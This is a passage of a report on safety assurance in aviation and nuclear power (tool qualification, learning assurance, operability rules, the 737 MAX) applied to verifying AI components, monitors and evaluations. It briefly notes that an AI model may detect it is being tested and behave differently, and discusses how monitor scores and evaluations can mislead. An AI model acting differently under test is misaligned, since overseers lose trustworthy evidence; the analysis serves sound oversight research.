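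Bev Littlewood and Rushby suggested a way of turning process evidence into a probability. Their 2012 paper on two-channel systems treated careful development as evidence that a program is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no relevant faults. A fault-free program never fails, however long it runs. If, to use invented figures, experts are justified in being 99% sure that the software has no fault that could open the reverser in flight, the chance that it ever causes this accident is at most 1%. By comparison, software that failed at a rate of exactly one in a billion hours would have nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet's 100 million flight hours.

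This comes closer than testing to explaining how process evidence could support the target. But no accepted method derives a figure like the 99% from a record of reviews and tests, and the experts who supply it may be overconfident. DO-178C is probably best understood as an effective way to catch design errors. It has a good history on conventional software, but nobody has demonstrated what failure rate it achieves.

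Aviation has no equivalent of Britain's limit on the reliability a nuclear operator may claim for one computer-based system. But aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, which pushes designers towards redundancy.

### Qualifying the tools

Software developers rarely do all this checking by hand. They use tools to generate code, run tests, compare results and measure coverage. An error in one of these tools could put a fault into the aircraft or hide an existing one.

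DO-178C requires the applicant to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody otherwise verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to follow this rule. A program that turns diagrams into code needs no qualification if engineers review and test the code it produces as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. Developers usually leave compilers unqualified too, because the tests run on the compiled program.

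The more damage a tool could do, the more demanding its qualification is. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Level of the aircraft software | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other work | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
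| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose the reverser's developers run 4,000 simulated flights in which the reverser must stay shut. The test rig writes a line to a log whenever a valve opens. An engineer would normally read the log, but the developers instead write a small program, the checker, that reports a pass if the log contains no such line.

In test 2,713, the software wrongly opens the valve, but the logging computer crashed a moment earlier, so the log is incomplete. The checker finds no record of an open valve and reports a pass. The checker hasn't put anything into the aircraft, but a potentially catastrophic error has survived a test designed to find it.

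If an engineer independently examines all 4,000 logs, the checker needs no qualification, though it also saves little work. If the team relies on the checker, it must qualify it, normally at TQL-5. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The team writes down what the checker has to do in this project. It must report a failure if a valve opens, and also if a log is missing, incomplete or out of order.
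2. The team tests the checker against those requirements, in the environment where it will be used. It feeds the checker logs with known faults, including a truncated one, and confirms that the checker rejects each of them.
3. The team records the exact version and settings of the checker and reviews its known defects.
4. If somebody later changes the checker or the format of the logs, the team works out which parts of the qualification it has to repeat.

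The truncated log in step 2 reveals the error only because someone considered in step 1 what an incomplete log would mean. A team that had specified only "report a failure if a valve opens" could have qualified the faulty checker. Qualification is also specific to a use, so the next project cannot assume the checker is suitable just because this one was allowed to rely on it.

If the team argues that its automated tests are thorough enough to omit a separate review of the code, then at level A the checker needs TQL-4, which requires more evidence about how the checker was developed. DO-330 requires less evidence for a tool that can only miss errors, because such a tool contributes to harm only if the aircraft software contains an error and every other check misses it too. Each check that the team drops makes it more likely that an error will get through.

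This is the closest precedent in these industries for verifying an AI evaluation. For the company with the coding agent, a program probably scored the tests behind the claim that the monitor catches nine dangerous commands in ten. If that program counts a crashed test as a caught command, the figure is too high. The company could have people verify every score, or it could test the program on results it already knows how to score. It should demand more evidence if it uses the figure to justify removing another protection, such as human approval of commands. Qualifying the scoring program would not show whether the test commands resemble what the agent will do.

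EASA has begun to apply the same principle to tools that contain AI. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

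### Machine learning on board

A neural network fits badly into this system, because no engineer can trace one of its learned numbers back to a requirement. The coverage rules also become nearly meaningless. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every part of a network contributes to some degree to every output. An applicant could therefore meet the coverage rule in seconds and learn almost nothing about the network.

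EASA's proposed replacement is "learning assurance", which the agency defines in its March 2024 concept paper as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The applicant first defines the conditions in which the network will operate, then shows that the data represent those conditions, that the trained network performs well on data it has not seen, and that it remains stable under small disturbances. Engineers train the network on the ground and freeze it. They must then show that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer, which may be much less powerful than the machines used for training.

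The rule on tools also applies to training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant who wants credit for the training process as a reliable way of producing a safe network must qualify the training environment. EASA prefers applicants to rely on that environment as little as possible and to focus their evidence on the frozen network.

Under the concept paper, EASA will also at first accept only applications in which the machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B, and it restricts networks trained without labelled examples to level D. EASA's reasons are that the industry has little operating experience and that ways of meeting the hardest objectives do not yet exist. Applicants may not lower the level of items inside the machine-learning part either, so they cannot avoid the limit by dividing a critical function between two less critical networks. These limits would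 bar a neural network from deciding whether to open a thrust reverser.

None of this was binding in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They contain general specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA has also yet to issue a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

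The technical standard is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, and only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

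The FAA has started with individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation, and the first approvals will be for learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a compact neural network to replace a slow conventional algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose this function, which is at level D, because the pilot can ignore the advice. They agreed on what evidence Collins would need to show compliance, and the usual assurance requirements applied to the network in full.

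This case is unusually easy because the old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input, so engineers can measure the network's errors directly. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images has no such reference, so people have to label the images.

The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the network they produce, an old criticism of DO-178C as well. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For the altitude adviser, such a requirement might limit how much the recommendation can change when the reported wind changes by one knot. These measurements would give regulators more direct evidence than a record of the process,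 but using them to show that a network meets level A would require the impractical amount of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the scope to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. An unsigned essay, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft would also let an applicant lower the required level by one step if the AI makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA adopts this, it would relax its strict 2024 position, but applicants would first have to prove the safety benefit.

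## What happens when a system already in service loses its verification?

A reactor's licence or an airliner's type certificate rests on evidence about the design and equipment at one point in time. Afterwards, pumps wear out, mechanics fit faulty parts, and operators miss periodic tests. Nuclear and aviation regulators presume that an approved system is fit, within limits set by tests, repair deadlines and rules for withdrawing approval. If they kept the full presumption of unfitness, each of these doubts would stop the plant or aircraft until someone resolved it.

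### Operability

An American reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work in each state of the plant, the tests it must pass and the time allowed for repairs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard versions that each plant adapts, including *Westinghouse STS* for reactors designed by Westinghouse. According to the NRC's summary of the underlying regulation, if a plant falls below the minimum they require, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow the remedial actions that the specifications permit.

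Equipment is "operable" when it can perform its safety function and everything it depends on to do so also works, including instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water and lubrication. A pump in perfect condition is therefore inoperable if it has no electricity. By the same definition, the coding agent's monitor would be inoperable whenever its feed of commands stopped, even if the model itself were running normally.

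If the definition were applied literally, one broken part could start dozens of repair deadlines. The specifications usually let operators follow only the deadline for the broken part, provided they check that no safety function has been lost altogether. One exception is the water system that cools the emergency diesel generators. When one train of that system fails, operators must also apply the rules for the generator that has lost its cooling.

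### A diesel generator out of service

Diesel generators supply a plant's emergency equipment when the grid fails. A typical Westinghouse plant has two, along with two separate connections to the grid. A generator spends most of its life switched off, so operators would not notice many of its faults without testing it. The standard specifications suggest these intervals:

- **Every 31 days**, operators start each generator and run it under load for at least an hour.
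- **Every 184 days**, they check that it reaches the right voltage and frequency within 10 seconds.
- **Every 18 months**, they simulate a loss of grid power, and they also run the generator for 24 hours.
- **Every 10 years**, they start both generators at the same moment, which could reveal a fault that separate tests would miss.

Operators may generally stretch an interval by a quarter, so a monthly test isn't late until day 39.

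Suppose generator A fails to start in its monthly test at 8:00 on a Monday. The operators declare it inoperable, and several clocks start:

1. By 9:00, and every eight hours after that, they confirm that the grid connections are supplying power.
2. If a pump that generator B supplies is also broken, they have four hours before they must declare its counterpart on A's side inoperable too.
3. By 8:00 on Tuesday, they establish that whatever broke A has not also broken B, either by finding the cause or by starting B.
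4. By 8:00 on Thursday, they repair A. Otherwise they must stop the nuclear reaction by 14:00 and begin cooling the plant down, reaching the next stage of shutdown by 20:00.

The third step guards against common-cause failures. For example, a delivery of bad fuel could disable both generators, so the operators would be wrong to rely on B just because it passed its test a month ago.

If both generators are out, the operators have two hours to restore one of them, compared with 72 hours when only one is out. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the limits differ so much. Suppose the grid fails once in 30 years, which is 262,800 hours, and a generator that is thought to be working fails to start once in 50 attempts. The chance of losing all power during the repair is then:

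One generator out for 72 hours: 72 / 262,800 × 1/50 = 0.0000055

Both out for 2 hours: 2 / 262,800 = 0.0000076

The two limits allow similar risk, between five and eight chances in a million. Operators have usually justified repair times less formally. Millstone Nuclear Power Station's *Proposed Revision to Technical Specifications* supports a seven-day limit by citing the remaining power sources, a reasonable time for repairs and the low probability of an accident in that period. The current standard specifications also let plants with an approved programme calculate many repair times from the risk.

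After generator A is repaired, the operators must still test it before it counts as operable. They may return it to service solely for the test, while it is still officially inoperable. If it fails, they may not simply repeat the test until it passes. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a guide for inspectors, says that passing a repeat test does not establish operability unless someone has found the cause of the failure or corrected the problem.

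The NRC can also extend a deadline. In *Benny Hill Explains the NRC Approach to Nuclear Safety*, Lochbaum (2018) objected that the NRC had let a reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona run for up to 62 days with a broken generator, and two at Brunswick in North Carolina for up to 30, when the normal limits ranged from three to 14 days. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that the NRC had penalised other plants for having an impaired generator for much shorter periods, in one case five days. It had also refused a similar request from the Cook plant in Michigan for 65 days.

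The comparison is not entirely fair, because operators who know that a generator is broken can protect the other one and bring in portable equipment, while operators unaware of a fault take no such precautions. Still, 62 days is about 20 times as long as 72 hours. Unless these precautions work very well, the extension allows far more risk than the ordinary limit does.

### A missed test

In the example, the operators know that the generator failed. Perhaps more often, a plant discovers that somebody forgot a test, and the equipment may be fine. Under the older specifications, operators could have to shut down the reactor because of a scheduling oversight.

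The NRC changed its position in *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), better known as Generic Letter 87-09. The agency called it "overly conservative" to assume that equipment is inoperable because a test is overdue, since equipment passes the vast majority of tests. It proposed giving plants up to 24 hours to do the overdue test when a shorter repair deadline would otherwise force them to shut down.

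This argument relies on a track record. If a type of valve has passed 197 of its last 200 tests, a valve that missed its test has an estimated 98.5% chance of working. Shutting down the reactor would therefore rarely be necessary, and a shutdown is itself a disturbance that can go wrong.

The permitted delay has since grown. In 2000, the rule allowed 24 hours or the length of the test interval, whichever was less. *Missed Surveillance Requirements* (Davis, 2000) presents an industry proposal to change that rule. The NRC approved a longer period for four reactors at Byron and Braidwood in Illinois, following an application in 2001. The current standard rule, SR 3.0.3, allows 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is greater, counted from discovery of the missed test. A plant that misses a monthly test can therefore have another month, and one that misses an 18-month test can in principle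 have another 18 months.

Operators may delay the test only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must evaluate and manage the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. If the equipment fails the test or they run out of time, they must immediately declare that the plant does not meet its requirements.

The 1987 argument supports the original 24 hours better than an extra 18 months. Past results show how often equipment fails between tests at the normal interval, and doubling that interval gives a fault roughly twice as long to develop unnoticed. The argument also fails when there are no past results. Yet a later revision lets plants use the delay in certain circumstances even if nobody has ever performed the required test, according to the NRC's guide for inspectors. Operators would then have no record of passed tests, but they could rely on other evidence, such as similar equipment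 or a test that covered most of the same parts.

The company with the coding agent could not use the NRC's argument either, because it has no record of past tests.

The rules are stricter for a reactor about to start up. Operators normally may not put the reactor into a state that requires a piece of equipment unless that equipment's tests are up to date, although SR 3.0.3 can apply here too. A missed test may therefore receive more scrutiny before start-up, when waiting is relatively safe and cheap, than at full power.

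### The presumption of operability

The same default applies when there is doubt about equipment that has passed all its tests, for example because an operator's routine inspection finds a crack or a manufacturer reports a defect in a similar part elsewhere. *Operability Determinations*, which the NRC still listed among its current guidance after September 2025, tells inspectors to assume that equipment remains operable once a senior reactor operator has declared it so, unless there is contrary information. The NRC calls this the "presumption of operability".

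The presumption ends only when it is apparent that a problem has a substantive effect on the safety function, or would have one in an accident. The equipment may still be operable, but the operator must then give a new reason for relying on it. The standard is "reasonable assurance", which the NRC describes as a high degree of confidence rather than certainty. Equipment whose condition is unknown must still be classed as either operable or inoperable.

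In the guide's example, a generator's bearing runs hotter than usual during a test, and the senior reactor operator decides that the presumption still holds. An inspector can overturn that decision only with credible technical evidence that the operator has not assessed, such as a rising trend in earlier temperature readings or a lower limit in the manufacturer's manual.

After approval, anyone who doubts the equipment has to produce evidence first. This prevents a reactor shutdown over a vague worry, but a serious fault may go unexamined because nobody has yet found enough evidence of it.

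Something close to this happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2001. Other reactors had developed cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about 15 cm of steel. Only a liner less than a centimetre thick still held the pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue for the American nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

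The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the agency seemed to have informally required absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. The Inspector General also found that staff had considered what an unscheduled shutdown would cost the owner, according to the NRC's published response, NRC (2003). The NRC's chairman disputed the report. An official in the Inspector General's office told ENR, a trade magazine, that the office stood by the report but had not concluded that staff gave too much weight to money or sacrificed public safety.

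Steve Long, who took part in the decision as an NRC analyst, agreed with his colleagues that Davis-Besse was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February, but he did not think this ruled out a significant safety concern. He thought the known facts already gave the NRC enough legal basis to order the inspection on time. The distinction matters because the staff had estimated the chance only of the failure they had in mind, and an inspection could also have revealed the one nobody had thought of.

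### Minimum equipment lists

Aviation is stricter about individual equipment. Under section 91.213 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may take off with broken installed equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list and a letter authorising use of the list (eCFR, *Inoperative instruments and equipment*). A similar rule covers airlines. According to the NBAA, a business aviation trade association, some smaller aircraft, including many with piston engines, can fly with broken equipment without a list if they meet other conditions.

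For each type of aircraft, the FAA approves a master list of equipment that the aircraft can safely do without for a time, sometimes under special conditions. Each airline bases its own list on the master list. The crew of an airliner may, for instance, be allowed to fly with one thrust reverser out of action, but mechanics must first lock it shut and the crew must calculate the landing distance without counting on it.

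Most entries also have a deadline, commonly three, ten or 120 days. The FAA has confirmed in a legal interpretation that even the exceptions for small aircraft do not let an owner fly indefinitely with broken equipment. The FAA's *Minimum Equipment Requirements for General Aviation Operations Under 14 CFR Part 91* (2023) describes the permission as covering items not essential for safe operation.

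Aviation can be strict here partly because the crew applies the minimum equipment list before take-off, when the aircraft is safe where it is. In flight, the crew follows emergency and abnormal procedures instead. The list also covers only known defects in one aircraft. If the fault is in the approved design, the authority has to decide whether to restrict or ground the whole fleet. An American type certificate has no expiry date, and the FAA normally has to find an unsafe condition before it can order a change.

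### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used a reading from one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

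Boeing ranked an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this ranking in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). The ranking depended on how pilots would react, which Boeing had tested in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Boeing had not simulated a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other effects of such a fault, which included a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

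Three assumptions in particular were wrong or went unchecked:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic".
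- Boeing assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would undo each before the next.
- During development Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, but it did not revise the ranking to match the danger.

The ban on single failures applies only to failures that an applicant has ranked as catastrophic. Boeing had ranked an MCAS failure below catastrophic, so it could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

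On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had replaced one of its sensors the day before, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had successfully tested it after installation. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

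Boeing had also known since 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which was part of the approved design, did not work on most MAX aircraft. It judged that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020. Airlines could not have applied a minimum equipment list to the alert, because Boeing had not told them it was not working.

#### The decision to keep flying

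On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling unwanted stabiliser movements, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. According to the House committee, the FAA assumed in that analysis that 99% of crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

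Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. But the figure covers decades of flying by a very large fleet, and only about 350 MAXs were in service at the time. If the risk is spread evenly over a life of 45 years, the chance of a crash among those 350 aircraft in four months is roughly:

15.4 / 4,800 / 45 × 350 × 4/12 = 0.008

That is a little under 1%, which helps explain why the FAA thought it could wait a few months for new software. This is not the FAA's own calculation, and the result depends heavily on the share of crews that would cope. The Lion Air crew had just failed to cope, and if the true share was nine in ten, the chance would be ten times higher.

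On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day. EASA did the same on 12 March because it could not rule out a cause similar to that of the earlier MAX crash. That day the FAA announced that its review had found no systemic problem and no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify doing so. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after refined satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

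Both agencies had little evidence on 12 March, so the outcome depended on their presumptions. EASA considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months enough to suspend the presumption of fitness. The FAA kept the presumption until it had data that pointed to a common cause.

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the MAX sooner. One had made a preliminary estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, although managers had not reviewed it and detailed flight data were lacking. But if any superficial resemblance between two accidents were enough to ground an aircraft, authorities would ground many sound ones. No MAX crashed during the FAA's three-day delay. The decision after the first crash did more harm, because the FAA then had four months to question the assumption about pilots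 and already knew how that crew had responded.

#### The return to service

After the FAA grounded the MAX, Boeing had to show again that the aircraft was safe, which took 20 months. In simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots found another problem: a fault in one flight computer could move the stabiliser. Boeing then changed the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other.

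The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 but required airlines to install new MCAS software, which compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree significantly. The new MCAS activates only once for each event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Airlines also had to make the sensor alert work, separate some wiring, train pilots in a simulator, and, for each aircraft, test the sensors and complete a flight without passengers. EASA carried out its own review and did not approve the aircraft until January 2021.

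### Unfit before approval, fit after it

The two industries reverse the default at approval, but they limit the new presumption in different ways.

| What is in service | When the presumption of fitness expires | What reverses it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety equipment | When a test is overdue and any permitted delay has passed | A failed test, or a problem that removes reasonable assurance |
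| Equipment on one aircraft | At set inspection and replacement times | A known defect, though the minimum equipment list may allow more flights |
| The design of an aircraft type | Never | A finding by the authority that the design is unsafe |

Presuming a system fit once it is in service is reasonable when the original approval was sound and the system has not changed. Regular tests then add to the evidence, and demanding fresh proof after every doubt would mostly interrupt equipment that works. The arrangement works best in cases like the generator, where a monthly test checks the function the plant relies on. Equipment that fails the test can stay in operation only for a short, fixed period.

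The MAX had no such protection against a mistake in its original approval. Mechanics could test its sensors, but no periodic test would have revealed that Boeing had overestimated the plane's pilots. From the first day of passenger service, the FAA's rules also gave the design the same presumption as one with decades of safe flight. The type had been flying passengers for only 17 months when the Lion Air aircraft crashed.

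## How far can an AI component, or an evaluation of one, be verified?

Engineers who verify a reactor's shutdown software or an airliner's flight computer normally have four things that are harder to obtain for a neural network: a specification, a design they can trace back to it, behaviour that stays the same from one test to the next, and tests that resemble real use. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX did not resemble real use closely enough.

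The specification is often the hardest part to supply. The monitor on the company's coding agent is supposed to block dangerous commands, but whether deleting a folder is dangerous depends on what the folder contains and who asked. Engineers could write a narrower specification, such as that the monitor must block every command that deletes the live database. Even then, a program can delete a database in many ways, some hidden inside scripts that look harmless.

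Traceability fails, as it does in aviation, because nobody can link a learned parameter to a requirement. Researchers can sometimes work out after training what part of a network does, but so far only for small pieces of behaviour.

Stability is less of a problem, at least for simple networks. A frozen network doesn't wear out, and a small enough change to its input changes its output only slightly, which Asmis could not say of the Darlington software. But the change may have to be very small, since an image classifier can change its answer after an alteration that no person would notice. Language models don't have this kind of stability, because their input is a string of separate "tokens" (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Their output is also usually partly random, and a vendor may update a model without changing its name.

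Representative tests are hard to design for any system with many uses. An AI model, unlike a pump or valve, may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

### What a mathematical proof covers

A test checks one input, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the problem in general form for a network that computes a function f, a set X of permitted inputs, and a property ψ that the output should have. The verifier, a program, has to decide whether ψ(f(x)) is true for all x in X. In practice it searches for a counterexample, an input in X that breaks the property, and showing that none exists proves the property.

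Most current verifiers work by calculating limits on what the network can output. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = y₁ + y₂

The x₂ terms cancel, so z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. The method that needs the least computation tracks only ranges. It computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, which gives a range for z of −4 to 4. If the property to be verified is that z stays below 3, this method cannot prove it, even though it is true, and the verifier has to report "unknown".

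Methods that use more computation also record how each quantity depends on the inputs, so they would account for x₂ cancelling. When that is not enough, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and for common types of network the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

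The best-known example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of an airborne collision avoidance system. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They found that 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, could replace the table. Each network takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

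Engineers had checked earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice somewhere in between. Guy Katz and colleagues therefore tried to prove ten properties with a new verifier, which they described in *Reluplex* (2017). The results were mixed in an instructive way:

- When another aircraft is directly ahead, the networks should never advise "clear of conflict". The verifier proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied.
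- When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a certain limit. The verifier proved this for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on four.
- In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.
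- When the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, one network should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The third result is a validation problem, because the networks violated a property that turned out not to matter. A proof is only as useful as the property it proves, and ACAS Xu was unusual in having a lookup table that defined good advice in advance.

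Katz and colleagues also could not guarantee that their verifier's answers were always right, because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would have been far too slow, so they limited the rounding errors instead.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

ACAS Xu is now an easy case. Researchers hold a yearly competition for verifiers, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 of its ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems, while the 2026 results list 13 tools and 30 sets. The overall winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN,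 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%.

These are some of the networks and properties behind that figure:

| Network | Learned numbers | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | Gives the right class throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proved, 662 disproved, none open |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 139 proved, 47 disproved, none open |
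| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Keeps its answer when every pixel changes very slightly | 123 proved, 77 open |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 127 proved, 33 disproved, 40 open |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Keeps its answer when chosen pixels change, from one pixel to all of them | 18 proved, none open |

The tool did better on VGG-16 than on networks a thousandth as large, so size is evidently not the only obstacle. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways. The two transformers in the competition were deliberately shallow and narrow, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion learned numbers, more than two million times as many as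 those transformers.

Memory is one practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard tools must fit both the network and their own working data on a single graphics processor. They split the network between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% for some wide networks. This helps with networks slightly too large for current tools, but not with a language model.

A faster verifier would still have to deal with the number of possible texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every permitted input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, texts of just ten tokens. A proof is feasible only if the permitted inputs have a structure the verifier can use, such as a simple grammar they all follow.

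The results for language models so far are correspondingly narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a verified component at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, that determines how to close a quotation. The researchers built the component themselves, so they did not verify the mechanism the original model learned. They also kept a counterexample from outside the range of prompts the proof covers.

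The sentence filter in the table is the closest of these to the coding agent's monitor. One version detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other detects whether a medical question calls for caution. The verifier found counterexamples to 61% of the properties, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist such errors. But a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a proof covers only what the filter does with those numbers. A counterexample may therefore match no real sentence, and a proof would not help if the language model gave a dangerous sentence harmless-looking numbers.

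If the company had a small filter with a precise job, it could probably obtain a proof that the filter does that job. It has to rely on evaluations for the agent and for a monitor that is itself a language model.

### Why a clean result can mislead

When an evaluation finds no sign of a dangerous ability or tendency, the model may be harmless, or the evaluators may have failed to bring out everything it can do. They can improve its performance through elicitation, which means writing better instructions, giving it tools, letting it try several times or training it further on similar tasks.

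Evaluations can greatly underestimate what language models can do. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, using fairly simple prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Newer models account for some of the gap, but anyone who had treated 29% as an upper limit on what language models could do would soon have been badly wrong.

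The test items may also be faulty. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare models. "Verified" means that people had screened the problems beforehand. OpenAI published an audit of the set in February 2026. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

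These two faults push the score in opposite directions. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which is the dangerous error when the evaluation measures a harmful ability, such as breaking into a power station. When the evaluation measures how well a model behaves, the dangerous error is a score that is too high because the model was exposed to the test during training.

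An evaluator may also get conflicting results for the same model. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes tasks of that length half of the time. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. If a company had set a limit between the highest and lowest figures, the model would have passed or failed depending on which figure the company used.

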